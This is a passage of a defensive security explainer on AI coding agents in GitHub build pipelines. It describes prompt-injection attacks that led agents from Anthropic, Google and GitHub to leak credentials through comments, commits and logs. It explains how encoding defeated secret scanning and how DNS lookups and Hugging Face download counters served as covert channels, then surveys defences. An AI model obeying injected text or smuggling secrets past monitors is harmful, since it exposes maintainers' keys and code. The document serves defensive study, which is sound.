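A build machine can hardly work without access to its code platform, and an agent can leak a secret through that platform by putting it in a comment, a commit, a job's log, or an artifact (a file that the job saves for download). The tj-actions attack used logs. In one line of attack, Isbarov and colleagues made three simpler attempts that the sandbox or the network limits blocked, then found a token that the agent could post in a public review comment.

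An agent can leak a secret by storing it where a later step will publish it. Nakibly and Babo describe an issue, filed in July 2026 on the repository of Google's Gemini CLI, that looked like an ordinary bug report but contained hidden instructions for the agent that checks for duplicate issues. The agent was to encode the repository token and store it in a variable named like its normal output. Any later step that printed or posted the variable would have leaked the token. The encoding would have defeated GitHub's log masking, and a reviewer who checked only what the agent sent out would have found nothing.

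It is unclear how many of the 43 attacks would have worked. Nakibly and Babo replayed them offline against five models, and one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. No model carried out any of them once the researchers removed the HTML comments.

Secrets can also leave through permitted third-party services. A build machine may need to contact a package registry, for example, where anyone with an account can publish a package. An attacker could have the agent upload a secret to the attacker's account, and a rule that checks only the destination address would not block the upload.

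Finally, a machine can reveal information through side effects, since an outsider can learn something from the mere fact of a request. The standard example is a name lookup. Before a program connects to a named server, it requests the server's numerical address, and that request normally reaches whoever runs the domain. If the program puts a secret in the name, the domain's owner can read it even if a firewall blocks the later connection. The security blog Embrace the Red reported that Claude Code's list of pre-approved commands included several network-diagnostic tools that perform such lookups, so a manipulated agent could leak keys without asking for permission. Anthropic removed those commands from the list.

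*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) points out that an agent's legitimate actions on the web can reveal private context even when the agent stays within its task and transmits no sensitive data.

### Comment and Control

Guan (2026), a security researcher, demonstrated credential thefts from three vendors' agents in *Comment and Control*. The instructions arrived in GitHub text and the stolen credentials came back the same way, so Guan did not need a command-and-control server, the kind attackers use to direct malware.

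Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review examines pull requests for vulnerabilities. It inserted the pull request's title directly into its prompt, and the commands it ran inherited all of the machine's environment variables. Guan wrote a pull request title that led the agent to collect the model's API key and the repository token and report them as a "security finding", which the workflow posted as a comment. The credentials also appeared in the job's log, which Guan considers the stealthier route because few people read it.

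Guan then worked with researchers at Johns Hopkins University on two more agents. Google's Gemini CLI Action published its own model key in an issue comment after the attack text overrode the agent's safety instructions with a fake section of trusted content.

The attack on GitHub's Copilot agent needed a person to trigger it unwittingly. Copilot starts work when somebody assigns it an issue, and it delivers the result as a pull request. Guan filed an issue with a harmless visible request and further instructions in a hidden HTML comment. Once a person had assigned the issue, the agent wrote the environment variables of the machine's running programs to an encoded 158-kilobyte file and committed it to a pull request. Anyone who could read the pull request could decode the file, which contained four credentials.

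These were demonstrations. An outsider could steal the model key from Claude Code Security Review only if a project had chosen to supply the key to pull requests from forks.

### Why Copilot's safeguards missed the theft

Copilot's case is the most informative of the three, because GitHub had added three safeguards that did not depend on the model's judgement.

Environment filtering removed sensitive variables from the shell where the agent ran its commands. But the harness's main process and a separate process that connected the agent to outside tools kept the full set. The shell could inspect both processes, as in Isbarov and colleagues' theft of the Gemini key.

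Secret scanning checked the agent's changes before they left the machine, looking for strings that begin like GitHub tokens. Encoding the token had changed every character, so the scanner found no match, although anyone could reverse the encoding without a key or special knowledge.

The network firewall allowed connections only to listed destinations, and GitHub was listed because Copilot has to push its commits there. The firewall therefore let the stolen credentials through like any other commit. It could not control who read them once GitHub displayed them.

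A better scanner might have caught this file, perhaps by decoding common formats before searching. That would make the attacker's job harder but not impossible, since there are many ways to rewrite a string. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) lists several that a human reader might also miss, such as invisible characters, look-alike letters, the spacing between words, and the order of fields in a data file.

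### How the vendors responded

Anthropic rated the flaw in its review action 9.4 out of 10 for severity and paid Guan $100. It blocked the one command Guan had used to list processes and expanded its security documentation. In that documentation, quoted by Lyons (2026) in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, Anthropic tells users that the action "should only be used to review trusted PRs". Anthropic also recommends that projects require approval before workflows run for any outside contributor. This advice is sound, but it excludes the people whose code most needs a security review.

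Google paid $1,337 and, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, added protective instructions to the agent's prompt but left its tools unchanged. Guan told SecurityWeek that the method still worked in principle against Anthropic's action too, with a different payload, but had not tried to bypass the fix fully.

GitHub first closed the Copilot report, calling it a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's code that GitHub had designed the filter to prevent this kind of theft. GitHub then reopened the report, paid $500, called the exposure an architectural limitation, and said it was looking for ways to restrict it.

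As of Lyons's April report, none of the three companies had published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software flaw. Guan objected that some users had pinned their workflows to a vulnerable version and might never learn of the problem. Automated tools that warn about outdated software generally depend on advisories and CVE numbers.

The firewall for build machines in GitHub's March roadmap would have the same gap as Copilot's, because its list would have to include GitHub.

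### Secrets in a download counter

Anthropic later had to close a channel that carried no text. Claude Code's web tool normally needs permission to contact a new site, but Anthropic had exempted about 98 hosts, including documentation sites and package registries, so that agents could look things up unattended. The figure comes from an attendee's notes on a conference talk, *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, by the researcher whose company found the flaw.

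One of the exempt hosts was huggingface.co, where anyone with an account can publish AI models. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-54316, explains that Anthropic had approved the hostname without limiting the approval to particular pages. The approval therefore covered every page on the site, including an attacker's. A workflow's restrictions on tools did not apply to fetches from the site.

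An agent can leak a secret by fetching public files, even if it uploads nothing. Hugging Face displays a download count for each model. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, its servers count every request for certain files, including requests for only a file's details. An attacker can therefore publish several models, have the agent fetch a file from one chosen according to the secret, and see which count goes up.

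Novee used 64 repositories, one for each character that could appear in the secret. The agent went through the secret in order, fetching a file from the matching repository for each character. The researchers read the repositories' fetch counters after each fetch, because the final totals would have shown which characters the secret contained but not their order.

This was Novee's third way of getting secrets out of Claude Code. Anthropic had already fixed a flaw that let an outsider run commands, and then closed off an option that copied the agent's tool results to the run's summary page on GitHub. The agent could still read files outside its working folder, which Anthropic had at first treated as outside its threat model, so the researchers only needed another way to send out what it read. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that Novee found its flaws in the vendors' own repositories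 with default settings.

The counter flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 onward until Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.163. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) says that users with automatic updates already had the fix when the advisory appeared in June, but a workflow tied to an older version needs a manual change. MITRE's record rates the flaw's severity at 6.0, far below the 9.4 for the review action, although either flaw could expose the same keys. The record listed no known exploitation as of June 23.

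### How much a request can carry

A defender can put an upper limit on this kind of leak without knowing how the attacker encodes the secret. Suppose a machine makes *k* requests, and each goes to one of *N* targets that the outsider can tell apart. There are *N*^*k* possible sequences of requests. The outsider can learn at most the logarithm of that number:

capacity ≤ log₂(*N*^*k*) = *k* × log₂(*N*) bits

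A random 40-character secret drawn from 64 symbols has 64^40 = 2^240 possible values, so it holds 240 bits. If each request goes to one of 64 repositories, the choice of repository carries log₂(64) = 6 bits, and 40 requests carry the whole secret.

The bound assumes that the outsider can see the order of the requests. If the outsider saw only the final totals of the 64 counters, 40 requests could carry about 96 bits, the logarithm of the number of ways to distribute 40 visits among 64 counters when order does not matter. Defenders cannot rely on this reduction, because an attacker can read the counters more often or create more of them. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* also describes a paid feature that gives publishers a timestamped log of every request. If the outsider can also tell which of *T* time slots each request fell in, the bound rises to *k* × log₂(*N* × *T*).

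An alarm on data volume is of little use here. The secret is 240 bits, or 30 bytes, and the machine encodes it in its choice of addresses, so it never sends the bytes themselves. Forty fetches of a small settings file might total tens of kilobytes, while a build that installs its dependencies can easily download hundreds of megabytes, so a threshold low enough to catch the theft would trigger on nearly every build.

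A cap on requests limits *k* directly. With 64 targets and a limit of 10 requests, the attacker learns at most 60 bits, and the remaining 180 are far too many to guess. The cap must be well below the number of requests needed to leak the whole secret. A limit of 39 would leave only one character unknown, and the attacker could try all 64 possibilities.

Restricting the number of targets, *N*, is much less effective than restricting the number of requests, *k*. Halving *k* halves the capacity, but halving *N* removes only one bit from each request. With 32 targets instead of 64, the attacker needs 48 requests instead of 40. An attacker who creates 4,096 targets gets 12 bits per request and needs only 20 requests, so a defender should assume a large *N* when choosing the cap on requests.

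The cap also has to suit how long the secret stays valid. A limit on each run is enough for a short-lived repository token, but not for a long-lived model key. If each run allows 10 requests, an attacker with 64 targets could file four issues and collect ten characters of the key from each run. For long-lived keys, the limit has to cover all runs together, or the owner has to replace the key before the total gets too high. Metere's design is similar. It tracks how much information each destination could have received and limits further messages accordingly.

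The capacity also depends on how a service counts requests. Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats* says the site counts everything one IP address downloads from a dataset within five minutes as a single download, so this counter gives an attacker less information than the one for models. But Hugging Face chose that rule to keep its statistics accurate and could change it at any time.

A cap protects large secrets better than small ones. The encoded file in the Copilot attack had about 158,000 characters, so sending it through 64 counters would have taken about 158,000 requests. A cap therefore keeps any sizeable body of private source code fairly safe from this channel. But no cap above zero can protect the fact that a private repository contains a particular unpatched flaw, because that is a single bit and one request can reveal it.

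A cap on requests also does not help if the attacker can choose the text of a request. An address on the attacker's server can include all 40 characters of the secret, which amounts to a choice among 2^240 possible addresses, so one request is enough. One name lookup is enough too, because a name can hold up to 253 characters. The cap helps only after other controls have blocked the channels that accept free text.

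### Comparing the channels

The table gives the usual case for each kind of channel. A particular service or workflow can be better or worse.

| Channel | Capacity | What the owner can see | What could close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct connection to an attacker's server | Whole files | An unfamiliar address, if someone records network traffic | Egress control with an allowlist |
| Comments, commits, logs and artifacts on the code platform | A key in a comment, or whole files in a commit or artifact | Comments and commits are in plain view, but few people read logs | Staged output, with no publishing permission for the agent's own job and restricted access to its logs |
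| Uploads to a permitted third-party service | Often whole files | Traffic to a familiar address | Approval for specific accounts or pages instead of a whole host |
| Name lookups | Most keys in one lookup | Very little, unless someone records lookups | A name server that answers only for approved domains |
| Request counts | A few bits per request | Ordinary downloads from a familiar site | Removal of the host from the allowlist, or a strict cap on requests |

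Channels that can carry more data are often easier to notice, which gives the owner some protection. A 158-kilobyte file of apparent gibberish in a pull request should make a reviewer suspicious. But an attacker needs only a few minutes to copy a key, and Lyons notes that the attacker can then restore the pull request's original title, close the pull request and delete the agent's comment. If the owner finds the leak the next day, replacing the key won't undo what the attacker has already done with it.

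Direct connections are the easiest to close, at least in principle, because a build rarely needs to contact an unknown server. Closing them pushes the attacker towards GitHub, which network rules cannot block without stopping the agent's work, so the owner has to control what the agent may publish there. Free text is hard to make safe even if a person reads it first, because it can contain the hidden encodings that Metere lists. A fixed set of labels is much safer, because at three bits per issue a manipulated agent would have to label 80 issues to leak one 40-character key.

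## Keeping secrets out of the agent's reach

A manipulated agent cannot leak a key it cannot obtain, even if outbound channels remain open. The simplest way to reduce what it can obtain is to give its credentials fewer permissions. Maintainers can go further by making credentials expire sooner, moving them to a job or machine where no agent runs, or putting them behind a proxy that uses them for the agent. Each of these methods generally leaves a thief with less than the one before, but each also makes some ordinary task harder.

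### Narrower permissions

A workflow can set the permissions of its repository token, either for all jobs or for one. An agent that labels issues needs to read and edit issues, and the maintainer can withhold every other permission. Permissions are also becoming more specific. For example, GitHub (2026) added one that lets a workflow read but not change Dependabot alerts, which are warnings about vulnerable libraries that a project uses.

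A thief who steals the token can still do whatever its remaining permissions allow. A token that can only read code is almost useless if the repository is public, because anyone can already read the code, but it exposes all the source code if the repository is private. A token that can read Dependabot alerts gives an outsider a list of known flaws that the project has yet to fix.

Publishing tokens can have narrower permissions too. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) describes a token that lets a workflow submit a new package version but not release it. A maintainer has to approve the release with two-factor authentication, so a thief cannot publish malware with the token alone. But a thief could still use the token to move dist-tags, the labels such as "latest" that determine which version people install by default, and point "latest" at an old release with a known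 vulnerability.

The drawback is that releases no longer run unattended, so a project that publishes every night would need someone to approve each release. Many projects will soon have to change their setup anyway, because in January 2027 npm aims to stop direct publishing with tokens that bypass two-factor authentication.

### Exchanging a signed statement for a temporary credential

A credential that expires quickly is less useful to a thief, but somebody has to issue a new one for each job. Identity federation automates this by exchanging a signed statement for a temporary credential. GitHub uses a standard called OpenID Connect for these statements. Suppose the date library's maintainers keep its documentation with a cloud provider:

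1. A maintainer configures the cloud provider to trust statements signed by GitHub, and sets the conditions a statement must meet to obtain a particular role.
2. In the workflow file, the maintainer gives the deployment job permission to request statements.
3. When the job runs, one of its steps requests a statement from GitHub and names the intended recipient.
4. GitHub fills in a list of claims about the job, such as its repository and the event that started it, adds an expiry time and signs the result.
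5. The step sends the statement to the cloud provider, which verifies GitHub's signature and compares the claims with the maintainer's conditions.
6. If they match, the provider returns a temporary credential for the role, and the job uses it to upload the documentation.

Trusted publishing is the same exchange with a package registry. The maintainer registers a repository and workflow with npm or PyPI, and the registry then issues matching jobs a short-lived credential for that package. GitHub, which owns npm, sped up the introduction of trusted publishing there after the Shai-Hulud worm. GitHub calls removing long-lived credentials from build pipelines the "number one thing you can do" to disrupt such attacks.

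### What the receiver checks

GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* lists more than thirty claims. These matter most to a cloud provider or registry:

| Claim | What it contains | What a check on it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The service that signed the statement | Statements from services other than GitHub |
| Expiry | The time after which the statement is invalid | Reuse of an old copy |
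| Audience | The intended recipient, by default the web address of the repository's owner | Use of a statement at a service it was not meant for |
| Subject | The repository, plus a branch, tag, environment or pull request marker | Requests from other repositories, or from the wrong part of the same one |
| Reusable workflow | The shared workflow file that the job runs, if any | Requests from other workflows in the same repository |

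Checking only the issuer would let any repository on GitHub obtain the role. Checking the audience as well adds little protection, because a job can request a statement for any audience. Most of the protection comes from checking the subject, which might be `repo:octo-org/octo-repo:ref:refs/heads/main` for a job on the main branch.

That subject is too broad for a repository with agents. A workflow that starts when a stranger opens an issue runs on the default branch, so it can have the same subject as the deployment job. If both jobs have permission to request statements, the provider can't tell them apart by subject. A maintainer can fix this by assigning the deployment job to an environment, a named group of settings that can include secrets and approval rules. The subject then contains the environment's name instead of the branch, so the maintainer has to restrict branches in the environment's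 own rules.

A stranger could also register a name that an organisation had given up, then create a repository whose statements matched the old subject. In April, GitHub (2026) announced a fix that added permanent ID numbers to the names, joined by hyphens. But GitHub names can contain hyphens and digits. BoostSecurity Labs' *Sleeper Squats* explains that an attacker could therefore register an organisation whose ordinary name looked like a victim's name and number, then wait for the victim to adopt the new format. GitHub withdrew the feature and later replaced the hyphen with an @ sign, which names cannot contain. Repositories created after July 15, 2026 use the new format by default, while most older ones keep the old format unless their owners opt in.

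### Why an attacker inside the job can still get one

None of these claims describes the program that makes the request. GitHub certifies that a statement comes from a certain job in a certain repository, which is true even if the request came from a malicious library in the job or a manipulated agent that can reach the job's request credential. Either request passes every check, for the same reason that the infected packages described earlier had valid provenance.

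Federation therefore protects a project from people who have copied something out of the job, but not from code running in it. Only the job that deploys or publishes should have permission to request statements, and that job should run no agent and as little third-party code as possible.

### A year compared with an hour

If a publishing token leaks at a random moment in its lifetime of *L* hours and a thief tries it *d* hours later, the chance that it still works is 1 − *d*/*L*, or zero once *d* exceeds *L*. For a token valid for a year, *L* is 8,760.

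| Thief's delay | Token valid for a year | Token valid for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Over 99.9% | 98.3% |
| 30 minutes | Over 99.9% | 50% |
| 1 day | 99.7% | 0% |
| 30 days | 91.8% | 0% |

The token's shorter lifetime protects against a thief who finds it in an old log or saved file, but it makes almost no difference to a program that uses the token within a minute. Code running inside the job is affected even less, because it can request a new credential and use it for the full hour.

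An hour is long enough for an automated attack to do damage. A worm can find a credential and publish an infected package without waiting for a person, and the package stays available after the credential expires. The malicious Nx releases and the unauthorised Cline release all stayed up for hours. A thief with a cloud role can copy a database within the hour or, if the role permits it, create a new permanent login. The wfx-loot attacker did something similar to keep access to victims' cloud accounts.

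The owner therefore needs a way to slow the attack after the theft. Staged publishing does this by making a person approve each release. GitHub says Dependabot now waits until a release is three days old before proposing it as a library update. This gives researchers time to find malware, but the delay doesn't apply to a developer who installs the newest version by hand.

Short-lived credentials also need support from the services at both ends, and a gap can leave a permanent token in place. Until September 2026, npm's trusted publishing could not move dist-tags, the labels that point to package versions. GitHub's *Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing* (2026) acknowledges that maintainers who had otherwise given up tokens had to keep one just to move these labels after a release or rollback. Maintainers can now allow trusted publishing to do this, but the permission is off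 by default because a manipulated job could use it too.

Keys for calling models are changing more slowly. In October, GitHub (2026) began a public preview in which an organisation's agents call Copilot's models with a short-lived token that belongs to an app rather than a person. The token comes from the app's private key, so that key must be stored where the agent cannot reach it.

### Separate jobs and machines

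Publishing happens at the end of a release, so an agent that prepares the release doesn't need the publishing credential. The maintainer can run the agent in one job, with only a model key and a read-only repository token, and use a fixed script to upload the package in another job. On GitHub's hosted machines, the agent cannot search the other job's disk or memory. Self-hosted jobs need different machines, or a thorough reset between jobs, to get the same separation.

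Maintainers can enforce the split by storing the secret in an environment. Only jobs assigned to that environment receive it. GitHub (2021) recommended adding protection rules, which can make a job wait for someone's approval.

An attacker who controls the agent's job still gets the model key and anything readable with the repository token. The attacker can also tamper with whatever the publishing job accepts. If that job uploads a package that the agent's job built, the attacker can put malware in the package without seeing the publishing token. The publishing job should therefore build the package itself from reviewed code. This takes longer, and it makes the agent less convenient for last-minute repairs because each one must be reviewed before it can go into the release.

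A developer's own computer usually has no second job to hold the credentials, but a sandbox can provide part of the same protection. In October, GitHub (2026) released a sandbox for Copilot with a policy that can deny the agent's commands access to the developer's Git and GitHub logins. An employer can make that policy compulsory.

### Separate caches

Separate machines may still share a cache, as they did at Cline. GitHub now gives a job read-only access to the default branch's shared cache if someone other than a collaborator can trigger the event that starts the job. This includes jobs that start when a stranger opens an issue or posts a comment.

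However, the rule depends on who can start a workflow, not on whose text the agent reads. GitHub treats scheduled workflows as trusted and leaves them with write access. A nightly agent that reads the day's new issues is as exposed to outsiders' text as one that runs when each issue arrives, but by default it can still write to a cache that the release job restores. A maintainer can prevent this with `cache-mode`, a newer GitHub setting that limits cache access by workflow or job. The release job can also run without a cache, though builds will be slower.

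A workflow that loses write access to the cache keeps running and logs a warning, but it can no longer save its downloads and partly built files for the next run. To get the speed back, the maintainer has to set up another workflow that fills the cache and is started by a trusted event, such as a push.

### Credentials not saved at checkout

Turning off token saving in the checkout action removes one easily found copy of the repository token. Other copies may remain within the agent's reach, so narrow permissions are still needed. Turning off saving also breaks later steps that use the saved login to push commits or fetch private code. The maintainer has to pass the token to each of those steps explicitly, which is more work but shows which steps use it. GitHub's June 2026 change to the action did not stop it from saving the token, so maintainers have to turn saving off themselves.

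### GitHub's planned scoped secrets

Some secrets reach a job only because passing them all was easier than choosing which ones to pass. GitHub (2022) added a keyword that lets a workflow pass all its secrets to a reusable workflow, which is one that other workflows can call. Before that, maintainers had to list the secrets individually.

The scoped secrets in GitHub's March 2026 roadmap are meant to end this automatic inheritance. An owner could tie a secret to a branch, an environment, a workflow file or a trusted reusable workflow, and GitHub would withhold it from a modified or unexpected workflow. Permission to change a repository's code would no longer include permission to manage its secrets.

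The roadmap targeted a public preview in three to six months and general release in six months, or about September. The feature was not on the list of protections that GitHub had shipped by July, and it does not appear to have reached a preview by early December 2026. For now, environments are the closest substitute.

Scoped secrets would probably have stopped some of the wfx-loot thefts, in which the attacker used a stolen token to edit a workflow file. They would have helped less where the attacker edited a shell script that an approved workflow already ran, because the workflow would still have matched the secret's scope. An agent running in an approved workflow would also receive the secret, no matter who had influenced its instructions. The main burden on maintainers would come when they reorganised projects, because renaming a branch or moving a workflow file could leave a release without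 its credentials until someone updated the scope.

### A proxy that holds the credential

Separation does not help with a credential that the agent needs throughout its run. The model key is one example, because the harness calls the model at every step. A credential proxy lets the agent use the key without holding it.

GitHub Agentic Workflows has the most fully documented design of this kind. GitHub moved the system from preview to general availability on its Free, Team and Enterprise plans on October 28, 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). The system's designers wanted agents to have "zero access to secrets", according to GitHub's *Under the hood*.

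The system runs the agent in a container, an isolated environment with its own restricted view of the disk and network, and keeps the credentials outside it. Two trusted containers run next to the agent's. The API proxy holds the model key, and the tool gateway controls access to tool servers, small programs that connect an agent to services such as GitHub through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Each tool server runs in its own container. The gateway and these servers hold the credentials for GitHub and other services.

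Suppose the agent has to summarise a bug report. The harness, which has no model key, builds a prompt and sends it to the API proxy. The proxy attaches the key and forwards the request to the model provider through the same firewall that restricts the agent's other traffic. The provider checks the key, bills the owner and returns the model's output. The proxy records details of the exchange and passes the output back to the harness.

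If the output is a request to read the bug report, the harness sends the request to the gateway. The gateway passes it to the GitHub tool server, which fetches the report with its own token and returns only the text. The harness adds the text to the context and calls the model again by the same route. If the report contains injected instructions to read the harness's environment, as in Microsoft's test of Claude Code, the agent should find no model key there.

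### What the agent can still ask the proxy to do

Like the release agent's proxy described earlier, the API proxy cannot distinguish a legitimate request from a manipulated one. GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns maintainers not to rely on the proxy to authenticate callers inside the agent's container. Malicious code there can send its own prompts to the model at the owner's expense. It can also use the tool server to read anything the GitHub token permits, which may include private code. The agent's job cannot write to GitHub directly, but that code can still leave through any other open channel.

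The limits on what the gateway accepts therefore matter as much as the hidden token. Maintainers can restrict the agent to named operations, such as reading issues. On public repositories, the gateway also filters what it returns by author, and by default it withholds text written by anyone who is not an owner, member or collaborator. A maintainer who wants the agent to triage strangers' bug reports has to relax that filter, which removes the protection where the risk is greatest.

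A coding agent needs the compilers and other programs installed on the machine, so its container exposes part of the machine's disk. *Under the hood* describes a read-only view with empty layers placed over selected folders. *Security Architecture* describes a mode in which the agent can read and write the home and temporary directories. Registry clients and the checkout action tend to leave credentials in those directories, so a maintainer who adds a login step before the agent starts should check whether the agent can read the credentials that step saves.

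Maintainers can also configure workflows in ways the design does not protect. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protections do not cover directly granted write permissions or custom jobs. A team that adds its own publishing job has to protect that job's credentials itself.

GitHub calls the choice to give agents no secrets a "fundamental trade-off between security and utility". Reading issues through a gateway is easy, but an agent that repairs a failing payment test may need to log in to the payment company's test service. To keep that login from the agent, someone has to write a tool server for the service, decide which requests it should accept, and keep it up to date. A small project may reasonably give the agent a login to a test account with no real money or customer data instead.

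## Restricting network access and published output

A team can't hide private source code from an agent that has to review it, but it can control where the machine sends data and what the agent publishes. Egress control limits which outside addresses the machine may contact. With staged output, the agent proposes comments and changes, and a separate job checks them before carrying them out. A team usually needs both for an agent that works on a public repository, because a firewall that blocks every unknown server still lets the agent post a secret in a GitHub comment.

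### What a network rule can match

Suppose the date library's tests download sample files from a cloud storage service. The service keeps all its customers' files under one domain name, and the rest of the address identifies each customer's storage area, called a bucket. The maintainers add the domain to the allowlist so the tests can run. But anyone can rent a bucket from the same service, so the allowlist now also lets a malicious dependency upload the job's secrets to an attacker's bucket.

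A narrower rule would prevent this, though narrower rules are harder to set up.

| What the rule matches | What an attacker can still use | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical address | Any other site at the same address, which is common on large hosting networks | Addresses change, so the list goes out of date |
| Domain name | Every account, page and bucket under that name | Someone has to list each service the build needs |
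| Path or type of request | Anything the permitted path accepts | The firewall has to decrypt the traffic |
| Account | The project's own account, if outsiders can read what it publishes | The service has to support such rules |

Many products stop at the second row. Depot, for example, lets customers write rules for addresses, address ranges and host names, and choose whether to allow or deny everything else.

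A firewall can usually read the domain name when an encrypted web connection opens, but not the path or the contents. To check those, it has to decrypt the traffic, and the owner has to configure the machine to trust the firewall's certificate. Some programs reject such certificates, and the firewall becomes one more place where credentials pass in readable form. Decryption lets the owner write a rule that permits downloads and refuses uploads. That rule would block the upload to the attacker's bucket, but not a request whose address contains the secret, or a leak through download counts like the one on Hugging Face.

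An account rule suits the storage example best. Some cloud providers let a customer's private network refuse any bucket that belongs to someone else.

GitHub is harder to restrict, because the build needs it and the attacker can use it too. An attacker can send messages in through GitHub as well as take data out, because anyone can publish a commit and a machine allowed to search GitHub can read it. Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached* describes a backdoor that contacted GitHub's commit search every hour as a covert channel. The backdoor was recovered from a customer's computer after a software extension was compromised in May 2026.

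### Monitoring before blocking

An egress tool in monitoring mode records each connection and lets it through, while in blocking mode it refuses any destination that isn't on an approved list. Harden-Runner, made by the security company StepSecurity, offers both modes. In *Harden-Runner Block Mode Now Available for macOS and Windows GitHub-Hosted Runners*, Kurmi (2026) recommends starting with monitoring, reviewing the policy the tool suggests from the recorded traffic, and then switching to blocking. Until that release in July, Harden-Runner could only monitor hosted macOS and Windows machines, which often hold the certificates used to sign companies' applications. Kurmi argues that blocking would have decided the outcome of several large thefts, but this is a vendor's claim about its own product, not a test result.

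Monitoring alone rarely prevents a theft, because a theft may take only a few seconds. A log that someone reads the next morning mainly helps them work out which keys to replace.

An allowlist built from recorded traffic depends on what ran during the recording. If malware was already on the machine, its server may end up on the list. A job that runs only at major releases may not have run, and it will fail the first time it needs an unrecorded address. A maintainer may then allow a whole domain to get the release out, so someone should review the exceptions later.

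### Why a firewall belongs outside the machine

An attacker who controls the computer a firewall runs on can turn the firewall off or change its rules. On a hosted Linux machine, where administrator rights need no password, a malicious installation script could therefore disable the firewall before contacting the attacker's server. Harden-Runner has this weakness on hosted machines because it runs as a step in the job, although it can remove administrator rights from later steps.

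If the firewall is outside the virtual machine, an attacker who controls everything inside still has to send traffic through it. Administrator rights on the build machine don't give access to the computer that enforces the firewall's rules. To get data out, the attacker would need a flaw in the firewall, a way out of the virtual machine, or a permitted destination that accepts the data. In practice, using a permitted destination is by far the easiest of these.

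It is harder for a firewall outside the machine to identify which program made a request. The firewall needs information from inside the machine to link a request to a particular step or command, and an attacker with administrator rights might be able to falsify that information. The firewall would still block the request, but the request might be logged under the wrong step.

### GitHub's three firewalls

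The Agent Workflow Firewall, part of GitHub Agentic Workflows, runs in its own container and shares a private network with the agent's container. It allows connections only to listed domains and logs the destinations that the agent tries to contact. GitHub writes that these protections hold even if an attacker runs code inside the agent's container. However, both containers share one virtual machine, so code that escaped from the agent's container, or that an earlier step ran outside it, could interfere with the firewall. GitHub is previewing an option to run the agent in its own small virtual machine, with the firewall outside it.

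Copilot's cloud agent has a separate firewall, the one that let Guan's stolen credentials through because GitHub was on its allowlist. According to GitHub's 2025 documentation, this firewall covered only programs that the agent started through its shell, not tool servers or the setup steps that ran first, so a compromised library in a setup step could contact any server. The Copilot sandbox that GitHub released in October 2026 runs on a developer's own computer, where the developer or employer can restrict internet and local network access separately. Restricting the local network matters in an office, where an agent might otherwise reach internal servers that outsiders can't.

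The third firewall, planned in the March 2026 roadmap, would cover everything on a hosted machine, not only an agent. GitHub plans to run it outside the virtual machine, where it would stay "immutable even if an attacker gains root access" (administrator rights). Owners could write rules for domains, address ranges, types of web request and encryption requirements. They could monitor requests before starting to block them, and each request would be linked to the job, step and command that made it.

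GitHub had not announced a preview of this firewall by early December 2026. The roadmap's target of six to nine months ran until late December, so the firewall was not yet late.

| Item in the March roadmap | Target for a preview | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on who and what may start a workflow | 3–6 months | Available |
| Lockfiles for workflows | 3–6 months | In preview since October 14 |
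| Scoped secrets | 3–6 months | No preview announced |
| Firewall for hosted machines | 6–9 months | No preview announced |

A lockfile records the exact commit of each action that a workflow uses. GitHub (2026) explains that a workflow can keep its readable version tags while the machine runs the locked commits, so moving a tag, as the tj-actions attacker did, would not change what runs.

GitHub released a package firewall in October that checks packages on their way into the machine, for example by blocking very new releases or packages with a malware warning. According to GitHub (2026), it supports only npm, is limited to enterprise customers, and works only on machines that their owners have configured to download through it. It might stop a build from installing a malicious package, but if one gets in anyway, it does not restrict where the package's code can send data.

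GitHub has planned an allowlist for hosted machines before. In September 2023 its public roadmap scheduled one for the end of that year, and GitHub later moved it to the second quarter of 2024. In April 2024, GitHub (2024) described another solution, in which an enterprise places hosted machines inside its own network on Microsoft's Azure cloud and applies its own outbound rules. Large customers have therefore been able to put a firewall outside the machine for more than two years. Owners of self-hosted machines can build one too, though Microsoft's *Designing GitHub Actions Runners on Private AKS* warns that a machine with access to private systems becomes part of the security boundary. A volunteer project that takes bug reports from strangers is unlikely to have either kind of firewall, and for now it depends on tools that run inside the machine.

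### How staged output works

Suppose a triage agent in GitHub Agentic Workflows is answering a bug report. Its GitHub access is read-only, so it calls a tool that saves the proposed comment to a file. The workflow doesn't check or post the comment until the agent has exited, so the agent can't see the results of the checks and try again.

The checks then run in stages. One checks that the maintainer has allowed the proposed kind of write, such as comments but not pull requests. Another limits the number of writes per run, and GitHub's example is three pull requests. Others remove unwanted content, including web addresses and recognisable secrets. A separate threat-detection job scans the proposal and, depending on the settings, blocks anything suspicious or sends it for review. If the comment passes, another job with its own write permission posts it.

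The agent's notes need similar treatment. Some agents save information for their next run, so a stranger's issue could lead one run to store an instruction that a more trusted run later follows. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* treats this as a form of cache poisoning. It defines four trust levels (merged, approved, unapproved and none), each with a separate set of notes that only runs at that level can write.

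Maintainers can first try a workflow in a mode that previews every output without writing anything. When one write depends on another, GitHub's *Safe Outputs* requires proof that the earlier write succeeded, and treats a missing or skipped result as a failure.

The design is less convenient because someone has to declare every kind of write in advance and the extra jobs take time. The agent also can't react to the results of its own writes during the run. If it proposes a pull request and the tests fail, a later run has to handle the failure.

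Staged output works best when the permitted writes are narrow, such as applying labels from a fixed set. If free-text comments are permitted, how well it works depends on whether the checks recognise content that shouldn't be there.

### What secret scanning misses

Many providers give their tokens a fixed prefix and length, so a scanner can recognise a token in the middle of a comment without knowing its value. GitHub has long scanned code this way, and in November 2026 it extended the scan to workflow logs in a public preview (GitHub, 2026).

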